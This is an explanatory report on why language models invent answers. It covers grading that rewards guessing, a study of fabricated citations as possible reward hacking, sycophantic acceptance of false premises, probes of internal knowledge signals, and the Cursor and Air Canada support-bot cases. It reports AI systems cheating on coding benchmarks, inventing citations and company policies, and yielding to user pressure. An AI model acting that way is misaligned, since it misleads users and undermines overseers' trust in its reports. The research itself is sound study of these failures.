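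Better grading would therefore give developers a reason to reduce guessing, but a model can follow the rule only if it can estimate how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues point out that this can be easier than knowing the answer. A small model that has learned no Māori can abstain from questions in Māori, but a model that has learned some must work out whether it has learned enough. The negative scores suggest that, for many of SimpleQA's questions, the leading models also had some relevant knowledge and had to work out whether it was enough.

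### Error rates in 2026

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports errors separately from accuracy. The website Live in the Future lists results for three models from spring 2026. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. That rate was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

These rates are presumably shares of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, since 57% and 86% add up to more than 100% and so can't both be shares of all the questions. If so, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions and abstained or gave a partial answer on only 6%. Live in the Future divides 86 by 57 and concludes that GPT-5.5 gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one, but on this reading the ratio is about 0.65.

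The site puts the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models at roughly 57% too, but these figures may be copying errors, because each model also scores 57 on a different index in the same table. Even if Claude Opus 4.7 was right only 47% of the time, it would still have given wrong answers to only about 19% of the questions, roughly half GPT-5.5's share. These numbers are secondhand, but they fit the pattern in OpenAI's own comparison, where strong models can differ widely in how often they guess.

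Benchmarks that count errors separately are still unusual. In April 2026, Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular evaluations used right-or-wrong grading. They mention a recent measure, the net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing helps only when a model is more than 50% confident.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that the well-known Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index began that August to give zero to attempts that cheated, for example by fetching a ready-made solution from the web. This removes the reward for cheating, but an honest failure also scores zero, so the change doesn't reward a model for saying that it can't do the task.

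### An experiment with invented citations

"Reward hacking" means doing well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. Naboulsi tested whether invented citations fit this description. An answer with sources looks better supported than one without, and a grader who doesn't look the sources up can't tell whether they exist. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis before running any models, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

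The test had 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine, divided equally among three types:

- Known: the work exists, and many later works cite it.
- Obscure: the work exists, but only 2 to 49 later works cite it.
- Unanswerable: no correct citation exists. Naboulsi searched several databases to rule out accidental matches.

The obscure questions mattered most because they could help distinguish between two explanations for invented citations. If models invent citations only because they can't recall the real ones, they should behave much the same on obscure and unanswerable questions, since they can't supply a real citation for either. Naboulsi expected invention to increase most steeply on the obscure questions if training had rewarded models for looking well sourced.

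The main analysis used twelve open-weight models from three families. Two families were different sizes of Tülu 3, which builds on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the third was OLMo 2. Each family included the base model and three later versions from successive stages of post-training. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation. On obscure questions, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions. After Naboulsi added three more models, the figures were 8.1% and 44.8%.

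OLMo 2's base model gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version. It had few chances to invent one, so the low starting point doesn't mean that base models are careful.

Most of the increase came at the first stage of post-training, when the model imitates example answers. The odds of a fabricated answer were about 10 times those of the base model after this stage and 17 times after the next, which uses preferences between answers. The last stage added nothing. This weakens the case that rewards are to blame, because a model imitating examples isn't rewarded for its own answers. It may instead learn from the examples that a good answer has sources. Developers could still have chosen those examples because they led to better scores, so the timing doesn't rule out an indirect effect of grading.

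### What happens when the prompt asks for sources

Naboulsi also asked each question in several versions, including one with no extra instructions and one that asked for at least two academic citations. The table shows the estimated share of fabricated answers from the original twelve models across all three types of question.

| | No extra instructions | Asked for citations | Change in percentage points |
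|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The difference between the two changes, called an interaction, is 47.8 points, and it was 41.5 with fifteen models. The increase for post-trained models hardly changed, but the fall for base models is less certain. The added base model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, much like a post-trained model, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

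Longer answers have more room for citations, so another version of the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of those answers, 28 percentage points lower than when the prompt asked for citations. Asking for sources therefore had a larger effect than asking for length.

The predicted concentration on obscure questions did not appear. The result from twelve models would be weak evidence on its own, because the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models, that chance was 83%, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

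Naboulsi judges the reward hacking explanation "possibly, but not proven". The main rival explanation is instruction-following. Post-training makes models better at doing what the user asks, so when the prompt asks for two citations, the model supplies two, whether or not it has real ones. This explanation doesn't require a reward for looking well sourced. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether the rate of invention changed.

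A further experiment shows that such a reward could easily arise. Naboulsi trained a simple grader on visible features of citations, such as their number and format, with no information about whether the sources existed. The grader scored the final model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the grader was mostly rewarding answers for having more of them. The experiment shows what a carelessly designed grader would reward, but not that any developer used one.

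Instructions can also discourage guessing. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32% across the twelve models. Leaving out a citation avoids inventing one, but it is not the same as saying "I don't know".

### A trace of invention inside one model

Naboulsi also used a probe to look for signs of invention inside the smaller Tülu 3 model. A probe is a simple program that tries to detect a property from the lists of numbers inside a model. It scores 1 if it separates two groups perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

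A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.947 on similar statements. It scored 0.434 on citations, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. But a probe trained on the model's own citations scored 0.886 on citations from questions it hadn't seen. The model's activity therefore differed between real and invented citations in a way the first probe didn't detect. Question difficulty didn't explain this, since a probe for difficulty scored only 0.522.

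Naboulsi points out that this doesn't show the model knows a citation is fake. Real and invented citations might differ inside the model for some other reason, such as how familiar the names are. The result also comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model, compressed to fit the available hardware.

The rest of the study has limits too. All the models were open-weight, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the percentages don't apply to the largest commercial chatbots. A language model with web access classified most of the difficult cases, and only Naboulsi checked its decisions by hand. In a sample of 150 citations, the model caught 78% of the invented ones, and about one in five of its "fabricated" verdicts was wrong. Its verdicts also became harsher partway through the work. Naboulsi corrected a separate flaw in the planned checking procedure, and without that correction the 47.8-point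 interaction shrinks to 33.5 points. The difference between base and post-trained models remains either way, but the rates are approximate.

### Going along with the questioner

A chatbot can also give a bad answer because it accepts a user's false assumption, such as that a kettle's light has a reset. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measured how often models correct a false statement when the user hasn't asked them to check it.

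The researchers took multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects and turned the wrong options into false statements, such as that sunspots increase every hundred years. They used these statements in three kinds of prompt: a direct question about whether the statement was true, a student's request for search terms or study materials on it, and a professor's request for academic papers on it. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered in five languages.

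When the user was looking for materials, the models objected to the false statement in 65.3% of their replies. Most models objected more often when the prompt asked directly whether the statement was true, so in many cases they could have corrected it but didn't. They also objected less often to statements the user attributed to a textbook than to ones attributed to a friend. Trusting a textbook more than a friend is sensible for a reader who can't check a claim, but less so for a model that rejects the same claim when asked directly.

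Many of the corrections were weak. Of all the replies to students and professors, 29.4% combined an objection with praise or agreement, which is nearly half of the replies that contained an objection. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share was 60.1%. In these replies, the agreement usually came before the objection. They averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained an objection.

To find out whether readers noticed, the researchers asked 300 English, German and Chinese speakers to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only replies that plainly called the statement wrong reliably lowered the ratings. Even after those replies, fewer than half of the ratings marked the statement as inaccurate, compared with about 29% after indirect objections. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that combined agreement with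 an indirect objection made a significant difference. The researchers split the participants into twelve groups averaging about 25 people each, so the study offers little evidence about why the languages differed.

As in the car-wash tests, models often failed to use facts they had, perhaps because people who ask for reading material expect a list. The original question bank contains some errors, so a few statements labeled false may be true. The participants were also paid survey takers rather than students with an exam to pass.

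When the researchers made each reply begin with "Wait a minute", the models objected to false statements more often, in some cases as often as when the prompt asked directly. The change also made the models object to some true statements.

### Whether users would accept more abstention

People who argue for better grading assume that users would be better off with a chatbot that says it does not know more often. Developers might reply that people dislike such chatbots. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on more than half of the SimpleQA questions, and few customers would keep using a support page that did the same.

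The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues doesn't measure how users react to "I don't know". WildBench offers a hint, because its questions come from real conversations and its instructions rank an unhelpful reply below a fair one with some false details. But the benchmark's designers set that ranking, based on what they thought users should want.

The objection has some force where mistakes do little harm. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the situation, since a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for an elevator. Suppose a correct answer saves the kettle company one phone call, and a wrong answer does as much harm as four extra calls. The penalty is then 4, and the bot should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. A bot helping someone think of names for a kettle hardly needs a threshold.

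Users' ratings could also be misleading. A customer given the five-second instruction may well give the chat a good rating before finding that the light is still on, while one told "I don't have that information" is disappointed immediately. If the company collects ratings when the chat closes, it will tend to reward the invented answer.

Kalai and colleagues mention options between a precise instruction and a flat refusal, such as hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking the user a question. The kettle bot could reply, "On many kettles the light goes out once the limescale is gone, but I don't have the manual for yours," which is more useful than a refusal. However, the ratings in *Pushback in a Haystack* suggest that many readers miss a softly worded correction, so the bot should put the part about the manual first.

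Users would probably tolerate more abstention if a chatbot abstained mainly when its answer would be wrong. A chatbot that declined to answer a random half of its questions would frustrate many users, and the same share of its remaining answers would still be wrong.

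## Whether a model registers that it does not know

For a chatbot to decline mainly the questions it would get wrong, something inside it must differ between questions it has the facts for and questions it doesn't. A common charge is that chatbots write "without regard to truth". Rehak's version is that truth is not a relevant criterion for a chatbot's responses. Researchers can test parts of this charge by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

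Someone who rejects the charge could be making any of four claims:

- Researchers can decode from the activations whether a statement is true, or whether the model has the facts.
- The model can report this when someone asks.
- The information influences the answer.
- The model aims at truth.

Evidence that a model's activations contain information about whether it knows an answer is not evidence that the model uses that information. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't use her bones to work out her age. A model's activations could likewise contain information that never affects its replies.

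### How a probe works

Most of this research relies on probes, the kind of simple classifier that Naboulsi trained on citations. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, use a typical recipe:

1. Collect statements with known answers, such as "The Colosseum is in Rome" (true) and "The Colosseum is in Naples" (false).
2. Run the model on each statement and record the activations at the last token in one layer. This gives a long list of numbers, h.
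3. Find a weight for each number, w, and a constant, b, so that the formula below gives values near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The model itself stays the same.
4. Test the formula on statements that played no part in choosing the weights, and repeat for other layers.

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights 2 and −1, and b were 0. A statement with activations 1.5 and 0.5 would get a sum of 2.5 and a p of 0.92, so the probe would label it true. A statement with activations 0.2 and 1.4 would get a sum of −1 and a p of 0.27, so the probe would label it false.

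The usual score for a probe, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Haller and colleagues' probes of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored at least 0.96 on simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals.

That is good evidence for decoding, but people supplied the labels, and the probe may have matched them using something other than truth. For example, "Colosseum" and "Rome" often occur together, so a detector of familiar pairs would do well on this test. Negated statements can check for this, because "The Colosseum is not in Rome" contains the familiar pair but is false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain statements in layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated ones, meaning they got nearly every comparison backwards. Familiar pairs could explain that result,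 but not why the same kind of probe handled negation well in the middle layers.

Haller and colleagues tried other changes, including typos, translation into French and Spanish, and Yoda's inverted word order from *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on the altered statements so that the probes could adapt. Scores still fell in all four model families as the text became less like ordinary training text. They fell even on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. A model may therefore separate true from false quite well in a textbook sentence but much less well in a customer's hurried message.

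A probe with only two labels also has to label every statement true or false, even one about a kettle that appears nowhere in the training text. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a method that allows for a third case, the most important one for invented answers, in which the model has no knowledge of the statement.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked directly for signs of missing knowledge. They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

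They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four subjects, some patterns were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The best "unknown" pattern responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the best "known" pattern responded to the real movie, "12 Angry Men", and the real Beatles song, "Yellow Submarine".

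To find out whether these patterns influence answers, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the activations while the model was running:

new activations = old activations + α × pattern

where α sets the strength. With the "unknown" pattern added, the smaller Gemma chatbot refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. With the "known" pattern added, it invented facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. The researchers had found the patterns in the base model, so post-training seems to have put an existing distinction to a new use. The pushes were strong, about twice the size of the activations themselves, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

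Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built a replacement model out of "features", patterns that people can often label, and used it to map which features affect which others. They then checked the map by turning features up or down in the original model.

When the model simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the chatbot which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said that it could find no record of him. The map suggests the following steps:

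1. Features that are active in any conversation with a user switch on a group of "can't answer" features. The chatbot therefore declines by default, which Anthropic calls a counterintuitive result.
2. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, switches on "known answer" features, which suppress both of these groups. The reply is then "Basketball".

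Turning up the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Turning them down for Jordan sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the chatbot named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed those features enough, the chatbot declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. If support bots work the same way, a famous brand name on the kettle could make an invented instruction more likely, even though the brand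 name gives no information about the light.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successful ones. The interventions often had to be very strong, and turning on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. The default to decline can't fully explain how later chatbots behave, since Claude expanded the unfamiliar letters PGGB into the name of an investment fund. Still, the two studies together make a good case that a signal about missing knowledge influences some answers, though the signal responds to something closer to familiarity than to truth.

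### Errors that resemble knowledge

If a model's activations mainly reflect familiarity, errors about familiar subjects should be hard to detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12,293 factual prompts in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. A model that wrongly completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is using a real association, because Obama lived and worked there. A model that says the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland has little information about her to use.

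Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the answer begins. They called an error associated if this changed the model's probabilities by more than it did for the average correct answer, and unassociated otherwise. The table gives the AUROC of several ways of telling each kind of error from correct answers in LLaMA-3-8B.

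| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the answer position to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The detectors work well when the model has almost nothing to recall and poorly when it recalls the wrong thing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect recall, not truth. Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers comes from the sorting method, which selects associated errors for their dependence on the name. However, these errors also resembled correct answers in tests that did not use the blocked connection. A score of 0.69 means that internal states may also carry some information about truth.

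Unassociated errors made up 84% of errors, so a detector that catches only these could still be useful. Associated errors made up 14% of all answers about popular subjects, compared with 1% for the least popular. Users probably ask about popular subjects more often.

The difference also affects how well a model learns to refuse. After Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on the associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for them to only 33%.

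### Neurons associated with hallucination

Other researchers have looked for individual neurons, the smallest computing units in a model, that are associated with invented answers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe that could use only a small fraction of a model's neurons. In six models, it predicted errors on trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy using fewer than one neuron in a thousand. Probes using the same number of randomly chosen neurons were 56% to 68% accurate.

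When Gao and colleagues then turned these neurons up, the models generally became more compliant. They accepted more false premises (such as that cats have feathers), gave in more often to users who disputed correct answers, and followed more harmful instructions. Turning the neurons down generally had the opposite effect, though the effects were uneven across tasks and models. Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons encode a tendency to satisfy the request at the expense of truth, which fits the way chatbots go along with a questioner's false assumption.

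Tests have cast doubt on the claim that such probes work broadly. Gao and colleagues' own probe for Llama-3.1-8B was right only 43% of the time on questions about things that don't exist, which is worse than guessing. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained probes on six subjects in five small models. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject a probe was trained on and 0.563 on the others. But some of the subjects were quite different tasks, including making moral judgments and finding security flaws in code. A wrong answer on those tasks is hardly an invented fact, so the drop may exaggerate how poorly a detector of invented facts would work on new subjects.

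*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models. Its probes detected errors well on trivia and biomedical questions, but they did not depend on a particular set of neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were closely correlated with others that the probe could have used instead, and retraining on resampled data often selected a different set.

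Turning off the chosen neurons did not make the answers more accurate. On trivia, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, while turning off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues take the drop as confirming that the neurons have a causal effect. But they counted refusals as incorrect, so accuracy alone can't show whether the model was inventing fewer answers and declining more often.

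Researchers may disagree about transfer partly because they expect a single signal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that some patterns related to truth apply to many subjects and others to only one. Its probes transferred well between most subjects but failed on sycophantic lying, where a model says something false to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the types together did well. Post-training moved sycophantic lying further from the other types, which could make these lies harder to detect than a chatbot's other falsehoods. Similarly, Naboulsi's probe trained on ordinary true and false statements failed on invented citations.

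### When a model could have had the right token

TrapQA tested whether a model had the facts by asking about them in separate conversations. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the correct answer inside the model during the same run that produced the wrong one. They asked eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 factual questions each and studied the first token of each answer.

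One of their three decoders, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. The correct token counted as readable if its best score in the middle layers beat those of up to eight decoys. The decoys came from answers to the same kind of question, such as other places when the question asked for a birthplace. This keeps a decoder from succeeding just by detecting that the answer should be a city.

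| Decoder | Share of failures in which the correct token was readable |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Logit lens with a correction for each layer | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| Same probe trained on random labels | 10.0–14.9% |

With eight decoys, random scores would put the correct token first one time in nine, or about 11%, which is close to the result for random labels. The real decoders did much better, but they often disagreed about which failures were readable. All three agreed on only 9.8% to 16.0% of them.

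The model outputs the wrong token because a rival has a higher final score. Ruscio and Thompson define the margin as

M = score of the correct token − score of its strongest rival

If the correct token scores 14 and a rival scores 15, the margin is −1 and the rival is about 2.7 times as probable. Researchers changed the final activations to give the correct token as much support as it typically has when the model answers correctly. The correct token then ranked first in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures, compared with less than 1% after random changes of the same size.

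The edit is only a limited cure. The experimenters had to supply the correct answer, and the edit worked at least as well on unreadable failures as on readable ones. It also changed only the first token, and just 30.5% to 38.0% of the full answers were correct. A model made to begin with "San" may still continue with "Diego" when the answer is San Francisco.

Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 cases per model in which changing the format of a question was enough to produce the right answer. Copying activations from the successful run into a late layer of the failing run recovered the correct first token in 55.6% to 88.9% of these cases. Copying them from a different question did so in at most 12.0%. The support for an answer therefore depends on the prompt as well as on what the model has learned.

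The paper's title refers to the feeling people have when they can't recall a word they know, but the study offers no evidence that models have such a feeling. Ruscio and Thompson warn against assuming that a model believes an answer because it can be read from the model's activations. They also corrected an earlier version that had processed the final activations twice, and withdrew its conclusion that models fall into two groups with different causes of error. The corrected results support the claim that answers can be decoded from activations, and show that a model can still give a different answer from the one decoded.

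### After a model accepts a false correction

A conversation can also make a model temporarily unable to recall a fact. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) began with questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user then contradicted the model more and more insistently, finally appealing to authority, until it accepted a particular false answer. The researchers saved the conversation at that point and continued it in several ways.

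Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B gave in on 300 of 313 questions. It answered 24 of those 300 correctly when asked again in the same conversation, and 267 when asked in a new one. A distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters gave in almost as often, on 62 of 67 questions, but returned to the correct answer on all 62 when asked again in the same conversation. A test that stopped at the first false answer would not have shown this difference.

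The fresh conversations also worded the question differently, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter test that kept the final question the same. Llama answered 16 of 46 correctly with the full conversation in its input, and 42 of 46 when only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment remained. No other model showed a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

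Wording had less consistent effects. Whether models gave in depended substantially on how the user phrased the pressure. But once Llama had accepted the false answer, rewording the question raised its correct answers only from 24 to 29 out of 47, which could easily be chance. These results are about the models' answers, and Dutta and colleagues note that claims about what a model represents internally need separate evidence. But the results do show that a false answer in a conversation is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

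### What models report about their confidence

The customer can't inspect activations, so a signal of missing knowledge helps her only if it reaches the reply. An influential early study of whether models can report such things is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath and colleagues (2022). As Haller and colleagues describe its method, the model receives a question with a proposed answer and has to choose between "true" and "false". The researchers don't use the word it chooses but compare the two probabilities:

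P(True) = p("true") ÷ (p("true") + p("false"))

If "true" has a probability of 0.30 and "false" 0.10, P(True) is 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models could use this measure to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Haller and colleagues found something similar with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. P(True) scored at least 0.96 on simple statements, in the same range as the probes, but its score fell faster than theirs when the researchers changed the wording.

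*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues along with later work, including a study in which models learned to predict their own behavior, and concludes that self-reports are "not mere confabulation". That conclusion is fair for reports that researchers have checked against the facts, but too strong for self-reports in general. Researchers calculate P(True) from token probabilities after giving the model six worked examples. A customer who asks a chatbot whether it is sure gets generated text, which may not match that calculation. Cheang and colleagues note that even leading models often express confidence that doesn't match their accuracy.

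### Which reading of "without regard to truth" survives

Probes of a model's internal activity separate simple true statements from false ones, and other internal patterns separate names that the model can recall facts about from names that it can't. Such information can also affect the answer, since changing the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku changes whether the model declines to answer or invents something.

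A model can have information about what is true, or about its own ignorance, but nothing ensures that this information determines what it writes. The familiarity of Karpathy's name led a model to answer without the fact it needed, and Llama kept giving wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly in a fresh conversation.

Whether a model aims at truth remains an open question. Developers trained the chatbot to decline when it lacks an answer, which makes its replies true more often. But a mechanism that responds to unfamiliar names can have the same effect without aiming at truth. The chatbot's failures don't show that it lacks this aim, because people who care about truth also misremember things and give in to pressure. Better evidence would come from testing whether a model uses the information it has to make its answers true when flattery, familiar wording or a grader's reward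 favors something false. Whether the remaining interpretation justifies the word "bullshit" depends on what it takes for a speaker to have regard for truth.

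## Invented solutions to customer problems

In mid-April 2025, people using the code editor Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched from one computer to another. Some wrote to the company's support address to ask why, and a chatbot called "Sam" replied. According to Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, Sam told one of them that the editor "is designed to work with one device per subscription" and described this limit as "a core security feature", although Cursor had no such rule.

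The customer, who used the name BrokenToasterOven, posted about the reply on Reddit. Many programmers work on several machines, so the rule would have forced them to buy extra subscriptions. One wrote that they ran ten machines at once and were cancelling that day, and others said they were cancelling too. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes a wave of cancellations, but neither Goldman nor Fisher says how many there were, and people who say on Reddit that they are leaving don't always leave. A *New York Times* article listed in the AI Incident Database reports that the bot told several customers about the supposed change.

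Three hours after the post, the company replied on Reddit: "Hey! We have no such policy." It said customers were free to use several machines and that the earlier answer was an incorrect response from a "front-line AI support bot". Goldman attributes the reply to Michael Truell, a cofounder of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, as does an article in The Register quoted at length in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Fisher mentions only "a Cursor representative", which also fits Truell. Truell also apologized on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and said the company had refunded the developer who raised the issue.

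The logouts came from a bug. Cursor had changed how it secured sessions, the records that keep a user logged in. The Register reported that the likely cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. On slow connections it created unwanted sessions. In *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user blamed versions 0.48.8 and 0.48.9 and noticed that two windows on the same computer logged each other out, which a one-device rule can't explain.

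Truell said that Cursor now labels AI replies in its email support, where they serve as a "first filter". A label warns customers to be careful, but it wouldn't have made Sam's answer correct. Cursor remained enthusiastic about support bots. *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reported in December 2025 that, according to Truell, an internal bot handled 80% of the support tickets from Cursor's own employees. The figure doesn't show how many of those tickets the bot answered correctly.

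### How the support genre shaped Sam's reply

Sam's answer resembles thousands of real support messages. The table separates the parts any support department might have written from the part that required a fact about Cursor.

| Part of the reply | Its usual job in a support message | Needs a fact about Cursor? |
|---|---|---|
| The name "Sam" | Suggests that a person has read the complaint | No |
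| "Expected behavior" | Closes a report of a fault by classing it as intended | Yes |
| "Is designed to work with" | Presents a restriction as a deliberate choice | Yes |
| "One device per subscription" | States the rule precisely enough to act on | Yes |
| "As a core security feature" | Gives a reason that customers seldom dispute | Yes |

Presumably someone at the company chose the name. The rest is a standard way to tell a customer that nothing is broken, and software companies often limit the number of devices. The program applied a real pattern to a product it didn't fit, as the kettle bot did with the five-second reset.

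The mention of security is harder to judge, because Cursor had just changed the security of its sessions. The bot may have had a note about that change in its input and invented a policy based on it. It may also have given security as the reason because device limits and security often appear together in text. The news reports don't describe the bot's instructions or documents, so either is possible.

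Customers may have assumed in their questions that the login policy had changed. In *Frequent Re-login Issues with Cursor Across Multiple Devices*, a forum user writes that the "login policy has become stricter" and asks which conditions trigger a new login. Nobody knows whether the people who wrote to Sam worded their questions this way, but it is a natural way to describe the problem. The easiest way to answer a question that assumes a policy is to describe one. The bot would have had to contradict the question, and know something the company was still investigating, to reply that there was no new policy and that the customer had probably found a bug.

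Even the real rule was hard to find. In the forum thread *macOs with virtualized Fedora*, a user called v-machine later asked about working on two machines. One reply said to use the same account on only one machine at a time, and another said that a single account works on multiple computers. A bot that searched the forum could have found support for either answer.

### The refund advice in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

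The best-known case of bad advice from a support bot is older than Cursor's. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The bot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could claim the reduced fare by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

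The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the same website, which said that the airline did not accept such requests after travel was complete. Moffatt relied on the bot, paid C$794.98 for the flight out and later C$845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused it. In a February 2023 email, an employee pointed out the link and admitted that the bot had used "misleading words".

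Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. A customer who claims this has to prove five things:

- The company owed the customer a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
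- The customer lost something as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this in effect treated the bot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The bot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada also argued that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers said the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

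He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. The damages appear to be C$10 too low, because the two fares add up to C$1,640.36 but the decision uses C$1,630.36.

Commentators often overstate the ruling's reach. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) says it established that companies are liable for what their AI systems tell customers. But the ruling came from a small claims tribunal, and an article for lawyers on Mondaq points out that it doesn't bind courts in the United States. In *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha say the same about South Africa. No reported case there has yet tested whether companies are liable, but they expect South African courts to reason similarly.

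The airline also defended itself badly, relying on its tariff (the contract terms for its flights) without giving the tribunal the relevant part. *Legally binding hallucinations* (2024), a post on a linguistics blog, quotes the law professor Jeremy Telman as concluding that nobody can tell whether a better-prepared company would have won. The basic reasoning is likely to last longer than the details, because it needed hardly any new law about AI. Companies have long been responsible for wrong statements they publish through their own websites.

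### Whether Air Canada's bot was a language model

The Air Canada decision doesn't support the claim that a language model invented the chatbot's advice. Rivers noted that the airline provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and he described it only as an automated system that responds to a visitor's input. *Legally binding hallucinations* nevertheless treated the advice as a language model's invention as early as February 2024, and PYMNTS still called it a fabricated policy in July 2026.

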